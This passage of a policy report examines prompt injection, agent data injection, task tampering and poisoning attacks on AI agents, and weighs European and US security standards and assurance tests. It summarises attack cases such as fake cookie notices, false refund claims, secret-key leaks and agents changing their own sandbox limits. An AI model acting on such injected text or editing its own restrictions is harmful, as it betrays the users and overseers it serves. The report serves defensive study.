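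Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that control-flow integrity does not prevent. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can make the agent follow its normal steps for closing such notices and click through to the attacker's site. The program already contains those steps, so the attacker does not have to add any. A policy on clicks is hard to write because the same click can close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried having other software or a second model check what the agent saw, but these checks cannot guarantee protection.

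### False data without a planted command

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. Choi and colleagues studied "agent data injection", in which the model treats an attacker's text as information from a trusted source. For example, an agent may treat a stranger's comment as one from a project's maintainer, or proceed as if it had already carried out a safety check. The agent still works on the user's task, but acts on false information.

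Choi and colleagues added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo. Against GPT-5.2 without added defences, ordinary planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and the new attacks 49.1%. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the new attacks. A low success rate for planted instructions is therefore weak evidence that an agent can withstand false data.

CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, but 23.1% succeeded in its normal mode because a bug removed the tags from values when the quarantined model extracted them. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's designers. Engineers can fix a bug like this, whereas nobody knows how to remove a model's tendency to be misled. Still, a design's guarantee applies to a product only if the code implements the design correctly.

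The same study also tested user approval. The three coding tools asked for permission before merging a malicious code change, but the reasoning they displayed relied on the attacker's false data and made the change look safe. A developer could have detected the attack by inspecting the change outside the tool, but the tool was supposed to save them that work. An automatic reviewer did not help much either, because it referred 14 of the 108 attacks on AgentDojo to a person and gave the right reason for only one of those 14.

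*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) studies "task tampering", in which an attacker changes the result of the task the agent is already doing. In one case, a marketplace asks its agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer falsely claims in the evidence that the refund should be $1,074.99. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the marketplace had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false answer would be ordinary misinformation.

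They tested 90 such cases on five models, with several versions of each attack. Without a defence, 17.0% of attacks succeeded on average. A defence that removes suspicious text from what the agent reads reduced the success rate to 2.4% when the buyer simply demanded the larger refund. But attacks that misstated facts, such as the amount authorised, still succeeded 12.1% of the time. Progent, which restricts the tools and arguments an agent may use, made little difference because the attacks used tools that the task required.

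| Attack | Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent data injection | None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Agent data injection | Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Agent data injection | CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |
| Task tampering | None added | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Task tampering | Removal of suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Task tampering | Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
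| Task tampering | CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL's 1.3% is less impressive than it looks because the agent rarely got as far as paying a refund, so it had few chances to pay the wrong one. The result also depends on policies that Zhang and colleagues wrote for these tasks, which required amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. They suggest a narrower check, where software accepts each important detail of an action only from a source with authority over it. For a refund, the payment system could take the amount directly from the order record and ignore any figure the agent got from the buyer.

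## Existing rules: the ETSI baseline standard and the EU AI Act

The defences described so far are optional for a firm unless a contract or law requires them. In Europe, two texts come closest to a general rule. EN 304 223, which the standards body ETSI published in December 2025, is a voluntary standard for securing AI systems. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it will not apply to any of them before December 2027. Both texts are probably broad enough to cover prompt injection, but neither Article 15 nor any numbered provision of the standard mentions it.

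### From a UK code to a European standard

The standard developed from a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, which the UK government put out for worldwide consultation in 2024, and from earlier guidelines by the NCSC and its US counterpart, CISA. ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025. It then gathered comments through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). It adopted the text as a European Standard on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The definition of "end-users" in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) still refers to "the voluntary Code", wording left over from the UK code. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK planned to update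 its code to match the standard.

The standard has 72 numbered provisions, grouped under 13 principles that follow an AI system from design to disposal.

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats. 2. Design for security as well as performance. 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility. |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. |
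| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and others affected. |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour. |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly. |

Most provisions apply to one or more of three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators build it into their own operations or maintain it, and correspond roughly to deployers. Data custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. One firm can have several roles. For example, a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model for its own help desk is both a developer and a system operator, and must meet the provisions for both.

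ETSI's drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. To claim conformity with the standard, a firm must meet the requirements but need not follow the recommendations. Neither creates a legal duty, although a customer can make the standard binding on a supplier by contract. The AI Standards Hub, a UK information service, expects organisations to cite the standard in supplier requirements and procurement.

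### Prompt injection in the standard

The standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software, but none of the 72 provisions mention it. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and system operators to ensure their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". The standard defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. A malicious email fits that definition, but the provision doesn't specify how resistant a system must be.

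Provision 5.1.2-6 is more practical because it limits the damage. It requires developers and system operators to assess the risk of an AI system's permissions when it interacts with other systems or data, and to grant only those it needs to function. Cline's issue workflow would have failed this requirement because it had shell access it didn't need. EchoLeak is a harder case because Copilot needs access to both incoming mail and internal files to do its job, so a firm could grant both and still conform. The provision ties permissions to the task, whereas Meta's Rule of Two also considers whether outsiders can write what the agent reads.

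Provision 5.1.3-1 requires firms to analyse threats and manage risks. Their threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) should address AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The last two extract information about the training data from a model's answers. A firm could consider all three attacks without considering prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a stranger's email that its assistant opens.

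Provision 5.1.3-2 fits prompt injection best. It requires developers who cannot resolve a threat to tell system operators, who must then tell end-users. No developer can rule out prompt injection, so in practice this requirement should apply to every language model that reads third-party data. But developers do not have to disclose an attack success rate, and a description of the possible impact is recommended but not required.

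ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which is not binding, does name prompt injection. It was written for the April 2025 specification, whose provisions have the same numbers. It warns that an attacker can make an AI system take actions, and suggests listing all the system's connections and asking a security specialist what harm it could do with them. Some of its other advice is weaker. For a chatbot, it recommends input validation "to prevent prompt injection attacks", but adaptive attackers have since got past every filter that Nasr and colleagues tested. It also rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot but a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. The low rating makes sense only if outsiders' text cannot get into those documents.

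### Poisoned data and altered models

The standard is more specific about data poisoning. Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they use it. According to the standard, this is because developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, which fits the results of the poisoning experiments.

The most useful detail is in Provision 5.2.4-2.1, which recommends but does not require that developers record at least the source of the data, such as the address of a scraped page, and the date and time of collection. If a researcher reports that a page contained poisoned text for two weeks in 2026, a developer with these records can check whether its crawler copied the page during those weeks. A developer who recorded only "public web crawl, 2026" cannot check this, but might still conform to the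 standard. Even complete records would not show whether the model had learned anything from the page.

ETSI's 2026 article, Wired-Gov and techUK all list "model manipulation" among the threats the standard addresses. The standard never uses the phrase. Its introduction refers instead to "model obfuscation", which it does not define.

Several provisions still help against altered models. Developers shall release cryptographic hashes for the model components they supply to others (5.2.4-1.2). These hashes can reveal later changes but not an existing backdoor. No provision explicitly calls for the customer to compare the hashes, although firms shall have processes and tools to authenticate their assets (5.2.1-2). A system operator that uses a poorly documented or secured model shall justify the choice in writing and share that justification with end-users.

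Developers and system operators must also re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use (5.2.3-3). This could expose a model that performs much worse than advertised, but a firm that complies could still miss a small edit like PoisonGPT's.

### Testing and the conformance document

The ETSI standard requires developers to test what they release as part of a security assessment, and system operators to test a system before deploying it. It recommends but does not require using independent testers with relevant skills (5.2.5-2.1) and repeating the tests after a major update (5.4.1-2).

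The standard does not require adaptive attacks, a minimum number of attempts or a maximum success rate. A firm could run AgentDojo's standard attack on an agent based on GPT-5 Mini, record no successes and count that as its security test, although adaptive attacks often succeed against the same model.

A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to evaluate systems against the standard's provisions, which could give auditors a common basis for judging conformity. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development, and ETSI appears not to have published it by early December. Without it, two firms can claim conformity based on very different tests.

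### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Its fifth paragraph then lists attacks specific to AI. Where appropriate, a system needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data
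- model poisoning, in which someone manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A system is high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or if it forms part of certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 15 would therefore normally apply to the NCSC's example of a system that scores CVs. It would not normally apply to a general email assistant or a coding tool such as Cline, although the best-documented attacks have been on products of this kind.

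Deployers have lighter duties than providers under the Act, such as following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system and keeping logs. But a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, a firm could become a provider by setting up a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

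The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, entitles such a firm to more help. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

#### Whether the wording covers prompt injection

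Much of Article 15's vocabulary comes from research on classifiers and doesn't fit prompt injection well. CEN and CENELEC, the other two official European standards bodies, are drafting a standard to support the article. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected one. An email that tells an assistant to send a file to a stranger doesn't fit this definition, because it isn't a slightly altered version of another email. The draft's examples of confidentiality attacks involve training data, model parameters and proprietary details such as system prompts, but EchoLeak exposed the user's own mail and files.

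Other parts of Article 15 are broader. The general duty to resist third parties who try to alter a system's use or outputs fits indirect prompt injection well. An email containing injected instructions is also an input designed to make the model err, if following a third party's instructions counts as an error. The draft standard supports this reading. It defines model evasion broadly, as altering a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, and defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately.

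Article 15 therefore very probably covers indirect prompt injection in high-risk systems. It is less certain to cover direct prompt injection, because the attacker may be an authorised user rather than an unauthorised third party.

The wording on altered models also has a gap. If a firm downloads a tampered model and fine-tunes it, the model counts as a pre-trained component used in training. But if the firm runs the model unchanged, there may be no further training, in which case only the general duty applies. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity, probably including hostile code in a model file, to other standards.

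The texts also define data poisoning differently. CEN-CENELEC's draft includes poisoning of data used in retrieval, ETSI's definition covers only training datasets, and NIST classes a poisoned document store as indirect prompt injection. A firm that finds a planted document in its store could therefore look for the remedy under a different heading in each text.

### Application dates and the draft standard

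The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I. The EU's stated reasons were late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Even then, a system put on the market before its compliance date will be exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A CV-scoring product launched in early 2027 and sold to private firms might therefore never have to meet Article 15. That may depend on whether replacing the underlying language model, which vendors do often, counts as a significant design change.

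The amendment also confirms another way to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers declare that their products with digital elements meet the act's security requirements. If that declaration also covers the Article 15 requirements, the AI system counts as meeting those too.

Providers can also rely on a harmonised standard, which is one written at the EU's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18282 for this purpose. ETSI presents EN 304 223 as support for the Act's cybersecurity provisions, but following it does not by itself give a provider this presumption of compliance.

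prEN 18282 appears still to be a draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for it, gives 15 July 2026 as the end of public enquiry. The draft may then skip the usual formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards do so if the enquiry has a positive result. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. This gets standards to providers sooner, but gaps that reviewers pointed out could remain in the first edition.

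Generative AI could be one such gap. The draft has a clause for each of the five kinds of attack in Article 15, with separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. It covers threats to generative models, including language models, in a single clause of about a page with no such headings.

The part on testing is more promising, with headings for red-team tests, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. However, when a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

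### The two texts compared

| | EN 304 223 | Article 15 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028, with fines for breaches |
| Prompt injection | Named only in the introduction, but within the general duties to withstand attacks and limit permissions | Not named, but very probably within the general duty to resist third parties |
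| Data poisoning | Named. Developers shall document the origin of public training data, and should record page addresses and dates | Named. Providers need measures against it where appropriate |
| Model manipulation | Hashes, repeated evaluations and a written justification for poorly documented models | Named in part, as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training |
| Duties on deployers | As system operators, they limit permissions, test before deployment, keep logs and pass on warnings | They follow instructions, monitor the system and keep logs, unless they become providers |
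| Evidence required | Records of design, data and tests, with no set test or pass mark. Independent testers are a recommendation | Technical documentation that demonstrates compliance |

The voluntary ETSI standard gives an ordinary deployer more security duties than the EU AI Act does. Under the standard, a system operator should test the system and restrict its permissions, whereas the Act assigns most security work to the provider. A language model's exposure to attack depends heavily on the mailboxes, documents and tools that the deployer connects to it, so the Act's division of work suits it less well than it suits a finished product.

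The Act does not generally require independent evidence either. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones currently involve outside assessment bodies. The provider of a CV-scoring system can assess its own compliance, although authorities can later ask for the documentation.

### The argument over broad wording

The case for broad, technology-neutral wording is that attacks change faster than standards. If ETSI had required an input filter against prompt injection in 2025, firms would now be paying for a control that adaptive attackers can defeat. A rule limited to injected instructions would also miss agent data injection, which involves no instructions. A duty to withstand crafted inputs covers both attacks. Broad wording can also apply to both a bank's fraud classifier and a law firm's chatbot, and the details can go in guidance, which is easier to revise.

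The main argument against a duty to "withstand" attacks is that nobody can easily check compliance. A firm that tried ten old attack prompts and a firm that hired skilled attackers for a month can both say they have tested their systems. Customers cannot tell which product is safer, and the firm that spent more on security gets little credit for it.

The wording also favours attacks from older research, which supplies most of its examples. An auditor with a checklist of data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference will look for those attacks first. Naming prompt injection in a provision would oblige firms to consider an attack that the standard's introduction treats as a distinctive risk of AI, without tying them to a particular defence.

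A broad legal duty can work if more detailed standards name the attacks and specify how to test for them. Europe has chosen roughly this arrangement, but the detailed standards are unfinished. TS 104 216 has apparently not been published, and prEN 18282 is a draft that devotes little space to language models. ETSI has announced a report on generative AI, TR 104 159, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. Its announced topics are deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright, and do not explicitly include prompt injection.

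## What an assurance standard should require of a deploying firm

The ETSI standard and the AI Act leave firms largely free to decide how to show that an assistant can safely handle a hostile email. US agencies, industry groups and a start-up have made more specific proposals for agents, but most of these are advice that doesn't require firms to prove anything.

### The proposals so far

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) asked developers, deployers and researchers how they protect agents. Its questions included what documents a model's developer should give to firms that build on the model, and how well firms can undo an agent's unwanted actions.

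NIST limited the request to systems that make lasting changes outside themselves, and excluded chatbots and retrieval systems that do not act on their own. EchoLeak might fall outside that scope, because Copilot only wrote an answer and the chat window sent the data. An assurance standard should therefore cover any product that reads outsiders' text and can leak data or do damage, whether or not it is called an agent.

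*Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup by the think tank Technology Policy Institute, counts over 80 substantive replies to NIST. Most often, they asked NIST to extend its existing security frameworks instead of writing a new one. Trade associations wanted voluntary guidance. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others argued that every agent needs at least one deterministic control outside the model, meaning ordinary software that always applies the same rule. Perplexity's support is notable because it sells agents. Its reply, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), draws on its experience running them for millions of users.

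NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research, including security tests that would let customers compare products. NIST's frameworks are voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that such frameworks often influence regulators' expectations and procurement.

NIST's control overlays would come closest to a checklist. Each overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one use of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, including one for assistants and two for agents. (Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) By 20 October, NIST had published only an annotated outline for predictive AI, so a firm with an email assistant had no overlay to follow. Even the finished overlays will be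 optional, and organisations can adopt as much or as little of them as they like.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, divides responsibility for securing agents in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Developers make models more robust, deployers restrict and monitor agents, and users decide what access to grant. Tool providers and outside websites also have roles. The brief recommends controls but sets no test, so it would not require a firm to prove anything.

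OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, ranks the hijacking of an agent's goals first in its 2026 list of risks for agentic applications. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is more useful to an auditor than a list of risks because it consists of testable requirements, graded by how much security a system needs.

AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for those agents. It requires an outside audit and repeated technical testing. An insurer has good reason to want hard tests, since it pays when a certified product fails, but a company that sells certificates also has a reason to make them easier to get. A buyer should therefore ask to see the test report as well as the certificate.

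### Inputs, permissions and limits

A standard should first require the firm to list every source through which outsiders' text can reach the model, and who can write to each one. For an email assistant, the list includes messages, attachments, calendar invitations, shared files, saved memories and the output of every tool. An auditor can check the list for omissions by comparing it with a month of recorded model inputs. That might take a few days for one product, but much longer for a firm with dozens of agents.

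The inventory can go out of date even if the firm changes nothing. Anthropic (2026), in its reply to NIST, points out that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change what it returns after a customer has approved it. A locally installed tool stays at the version the customer inspected. The inventory should record which tools can change remotely, and software should block any source that isn't in the inventory.

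Permissions should depend on whose text the model has read. For example, software could stop an assistant from searching the mailbox once it has opened a stranger's message. An auditor would need a list of the tools allowed for each source, and could check that the software enforces it. Most of the inconvenience falls on users. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an assistant that updates a calendar from the inbox every day, which is much less useful if someone has to renew its permissions each time.

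Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and OWASP contributor, warns that attacks can work even when an agent has only two of the three properties in Willison's lethal trifecta (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). This is a good reason not to treat the trifecta as a complete test.

Software outside the model should enforce the limits on the model's actions. An auditor can test this by replacing the model with a short program that requests every forbidden action, such as sending mail without approval, and checking that the surrounding software blocks each one. This simulates a model that obeys the attacker completely, so the result does not depend on how persuasive an injection is. The result also remains valid when the vendor changes the model, as long as the tools and the surrounding software stay the same.

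The test is only as good as its list of forbidden actions. Fogel describes attacks in which lists of approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission for everything the attack needed. In other cases, the agent's output changed the boundaries of its own sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. An auditor should therefore also test harmful combinations of permitted actions and check that the agent cannot edit its own restrictions. Strict limits can also reduce how much work the agent completes, as the tests of CaMeL showed.

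### Testing, and testing again

Even with good limits, a misled model can still write a false summary or a bad draft, so a firm needs to know how often attackers can mislead it. Independent testers should adapt their attacks to the firm's product and try each one repeatedly, because models are often non-deterministic, as Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) notes.

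The test report should state what the testers knew, how many goals they pursued, how many times they attempted each, and how many they reached at least once. It should also state how much ordinary work the product completed with its defences on. An auditor can then rerun a sample of the attacks. Skilled testers are expensive, and the trade association ACT told NIST not to assume that every company has the resources of the largest ones. Small firms could share the cost by relying on a vendor's test of a standard configuration and paying only to test what they change.

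The main weakness of such tests is that testers differ in skill, and a firm that hires its own can choose lenient ones. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure improvements in agent security, and says that deployers in regulated sectors need standard methods for testing threats such as prompt injection in their own use cases. Until those methods exist, a standard can require testers to publish how they test but cannot make their scores comparable.

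A new model version can invalidate earlier security test results. A firm should rerun known attacks after every model update, and commission new adaptive attacks at least once a year and whenever it adds a tool or data source. As evidence, it would keep a dated list of model versions with a test result for each. Vendors may update hosted models too often for a full test each time, and rerunning old attacks can miss new weaknesses.

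*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to keep testing. NIST describes the result as a proof, based on mathematician Kurt Gödel's logic, that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against all adaptive prompts. NIST concludes that firms should keep monitoring and updating their systems. But the updated guardrails are also a fixed set until the next update, so the theorem still applies to them. The theorem also does not show how hard it is to find a successful attack, which is what a deployer most needs to know.

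### Records of origin and logs

A deployer should be able to name the exact model version it uses and the supplier, and to produce a matching hash if it downloaded the model. It should also record the source and date of every document in its retrieval store, so that an auditor can pick documents at random and trace them to their sources. Keeping these records takes little effort for new documents, but reconstructing the history of an old archive could take months.

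A firm that rents a model cannot do the same for the training data, because it depends on what the developer discloses. Some replies to NIST proposed "nutrition labels" for data and cryptographic proof of where data came from. These records would help a firm trace affected material, but like a signature on a model, they would not prove that the contents are safe.

Logs help explain what an agent did. Kotz describes a filing by two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, that calls for durable logs distinguishing what a person intended from what an agent carried out. An auditor could choose 20 actions from the previous month and have the firm reconstruct who made each request, what the model had read, which tool it used and who approved the action.

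Logs of this kind contain private mail, so they are expensive to protect and attractive to thieves. Deleting them early is also risky, because an agent can save planted text to its memory and act on it months later, when, as Anthropic points out, the original source may be gone. A firm can reduce both risks by deleting most message text after a short period but keeping the source and date of each memory for as long as the memory exists.

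### Incidents and undisclosed flaws

A standard should require firms to report successful injections to the people affected, and serious ones to a public authority as well. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* recommended telling affected parties, the government and the public about certain incidents. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, so it would exclude successful prompt injections.

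Older US guidance has the opposite gap. Anthropic notes that NIST's general guidance on cybersecurity incidents defines them as events "without lawful authority" and that all seven of its examples begin with an attacker. The guidance fits a compromised email account better than an agent that uses the permissions it was granted in a way nobody wanted.

A firm's duty to report an incident should depend on the harm done, and the firm should report the cause once it is known. If an assistant deletes too much mail, for example, it may have misunderstood its user or followed instructions in a stranger's message, and the firm may need days to find out which. An auditor could check compliance by comparing the firm's reports with its internal records of complaints and reversed actions. Firms may object that reporting invites lawsuits and that a low threshold would send authorities too many reports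 of trivial mistakes. Setting a minimum level of harm would reduce the trivial reports but wouldn't remove the risk of lawsuits.

Deployers also depend on vendors to tell them about flaws. In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on three AI tools that work with GitHub projects: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Johns Hopkins University researchers helped. The attack used text that outsiders could write on GitHub to make the tools reveal secret keys. According to Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reproduces, Guan got past all three further protections that GitHub had added to its agent.

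Anthropic paid a $100 reward for the reports, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Guan gives Google's payment as $1,337. None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Guan told The Register that some users were certainly still on a vulnerable version and "may never know they are vulnerable".

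Microsoft published an entry for EchoLeak, although customers did not need to act. The GitHub tools needed an advisory more, because customers can keep running an old version in their own automated workflows. Software that checks for known flaws relies on catalogues such as CVE, so without an entry it would probably not have warned those customers.

An advisory can describe the missing safeguard, for example that a tool could read secret keys while processing strangers' comments, and list the affected versions and settings without including an attack. Vendors reasonably argue against an entry for every successful prompt, because thousands of differently worded prompts may exploit one weakness, no patch stops them all, and publishing the wording helps attackers. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a similar public database for AI flaws in their replies to NIST.

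A standard for deployers can require a firm to have a contract in which its vendor promises to report confirmed injection flaws within a fixed period, since the standard cannot bind vendors directly. An auditor can check the contract and the notices the firm has received. Small customers may lack the power to negotiate such a term, so large buyers and governments would probably have to demand it first.

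### A signature on the remaining risk

Finally, a named executive should sign a short statement of residual risk that describes the worst thing the assistant could still do, who would be harmed, how the firm would notice, and what would make it switch the assistant off. The auditor can check that the statement matches the system's actual permissions and the latest test results. The statement takes little effort to write, but signing it may make the executive easier to blame after an incident.

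Such statements can become a formality in which an executive signs off on a probability that nobody can calculate. They should therefore put more weight on the largest possible loss, which depends on permissions the firm controls. For example, "The assistant could draft a false reply, but cannot send it" is more informative than "The risk of prompt injection is low".

### An assurance case for an email assistant

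An assurance case is a written argument that a system meets a stated requirement, with evidence for each step. Suppose an insurance broker has an assistant that summarises mail, searches the mailbox and drafts replies. The broker's main claim is that text from outsiders cannot make the assistant send anything outside the firm unless an employee approves the recipient and the wording. The figures below are invented for illustration.

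| Supporting claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The broker knows every route by which outsiders' text reaches the model | An inventory of nine sources, and 30 days of recorded inputs that contain no others | The vendor could add a source in an update |
| No message leaves without approval | A test program in place of the model tried 60 ways to send mail, and the software refused every one | Employees may approve drafts without reading them |
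| Data cannot leave another way | The chat window loads no outside images, and the network allows connections to three addresses | One of those addresses might pass requests on, as in EchoLeak |
| Attackers can seldom get the draft they want | Outside testers pursued 40 goals, with up to 25 attempts each, and reached three | The result applies to one version of the model |
| The broker can reconstruct what happened | Staff traced 20 randomly chosen messages to a request, the sources read and an approver | The broker deletes logs after 90 days, but memories last longer |

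The evidence for the second claim is strong because the software gives the same answer every time. The evidence for the fourth is weaker because the testers had only 40 goals. They reached 7.5% of them, but the true share could be as high as 18% (one-sided 95% confidence bound).

Suppose five attackers a year target the broker, each as skilled and persistent as the testers, and that employees approve half of the malicious drafts. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

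5 × 0.075 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19

or about one every five years. With the 18% figure, it is about one every two years. But the broker has no evidence for either the five attackers or the employees' 50% approval rate, and doubling either number doubles the answer. An auditor should not accept the result as a measurement. It is useful because it shows how much the case depends on employees reading drafts carefully.

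The broker could measure that by occasionally inserting a harmless but obviously wrong draft and counting how many employees approve it. If most of the wrong drafts are approved, the main claim is still true, since someone approved every message, but it no longer gives much protection. The broker should then remove the assistant's access to the mailbox while it reads outside mail, or give up automatic drafting for outsiders. It could also allow the assistant to write only to people the employee has written to before, which would keep the data from most strangers but not from an attacker who is a known client.

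### Process duties or pass marks

Trade associations asked NIST for flexible guidance partly because a fixed requirement can become obsolete. Anthropic similarly warns that prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. The opposing view is that a duty to "test appropriately" lets a firm pass with a trivial test.

Researchers at Princeton argued in their reply to NIST that agents in critical infrastructure need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, 99.9% means an average of one failure a day, and 99.999% means one every 100 days. These targets are useful for accidental errors but less useful for prompt injection, because an attacker who finds a successful injection can keep using it.

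The standard should set pass marks for the software limits but not for the model. A firm should fail if its software allows even one forbidden action in the auditor's test, since engineers can fix the cause. For the model, the standard should set a minimum testing effort, such as the number of goals and attempts, and require the firm to disclose the result. Setting a maximum attack success rate instead would reward firms for hiring weak testers.

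### Vendor or deployer

The Frontier Model Forum's brief gives deployers concrete tasks, including isolating agents, restricting their permissions and monitoring them. It is vaguer about developers, who it says have "ongoing work to do" on prompt injection. The Forum's members are developers, so they benefit from this division of responsibility, but it is partly right. Deployers usually can't retrain a model, so that work falls to the developer, but only the deployer knows what the assistant can reach within the firm, such as the payroll folder.

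Whoever controlled the setting that failed should be responsible for the failure. Cline's developers were responsible for giving Claude access to the shell. Microsoft was responsible for the Copilot chat window that loaded images automatically, because its customers did not design it. A vendor should also be responsible for unsafe default settings, because many small firms will never change them. The deployer remains responsible for choosing the product and connecting it to its own data.

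### Whether to refuse some uses

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners have told organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The AI Now Institute, a research group, warns against using them to check software libraries for security problems, which many security teams would consider beneficial. It found that an attacker could hide instructions in a library's source code to attack Claude Code or Codex during such a check. The attack worked with the tools' automatic approval modes and needed no special configuration.

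Anthropic argues that excessive restrictions would sacrifice economic benefits and give less careful competitors an advantage. It calls the present threat environment "relatively benign" and prefers gradual release, as when it first offered its browser agent to about 1,000 subscribers. Its list of threats comes from its own research "rather than observed incidents", but the unauthorised Cline release had happened three weeks before it wrote to NIST.

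A standard should prohibit any deployment in which a model could, by following a single instruction, cause serious, irreversible harm before other software or a person has a real chance to stop it. A ban on whole categories of use would be too broad. For example, a coding tool can examine a suspicious library on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and has no access to the firm's network, and a person can then review its findings. The same tool should not do this work on a developer's own computer with automatic approval.
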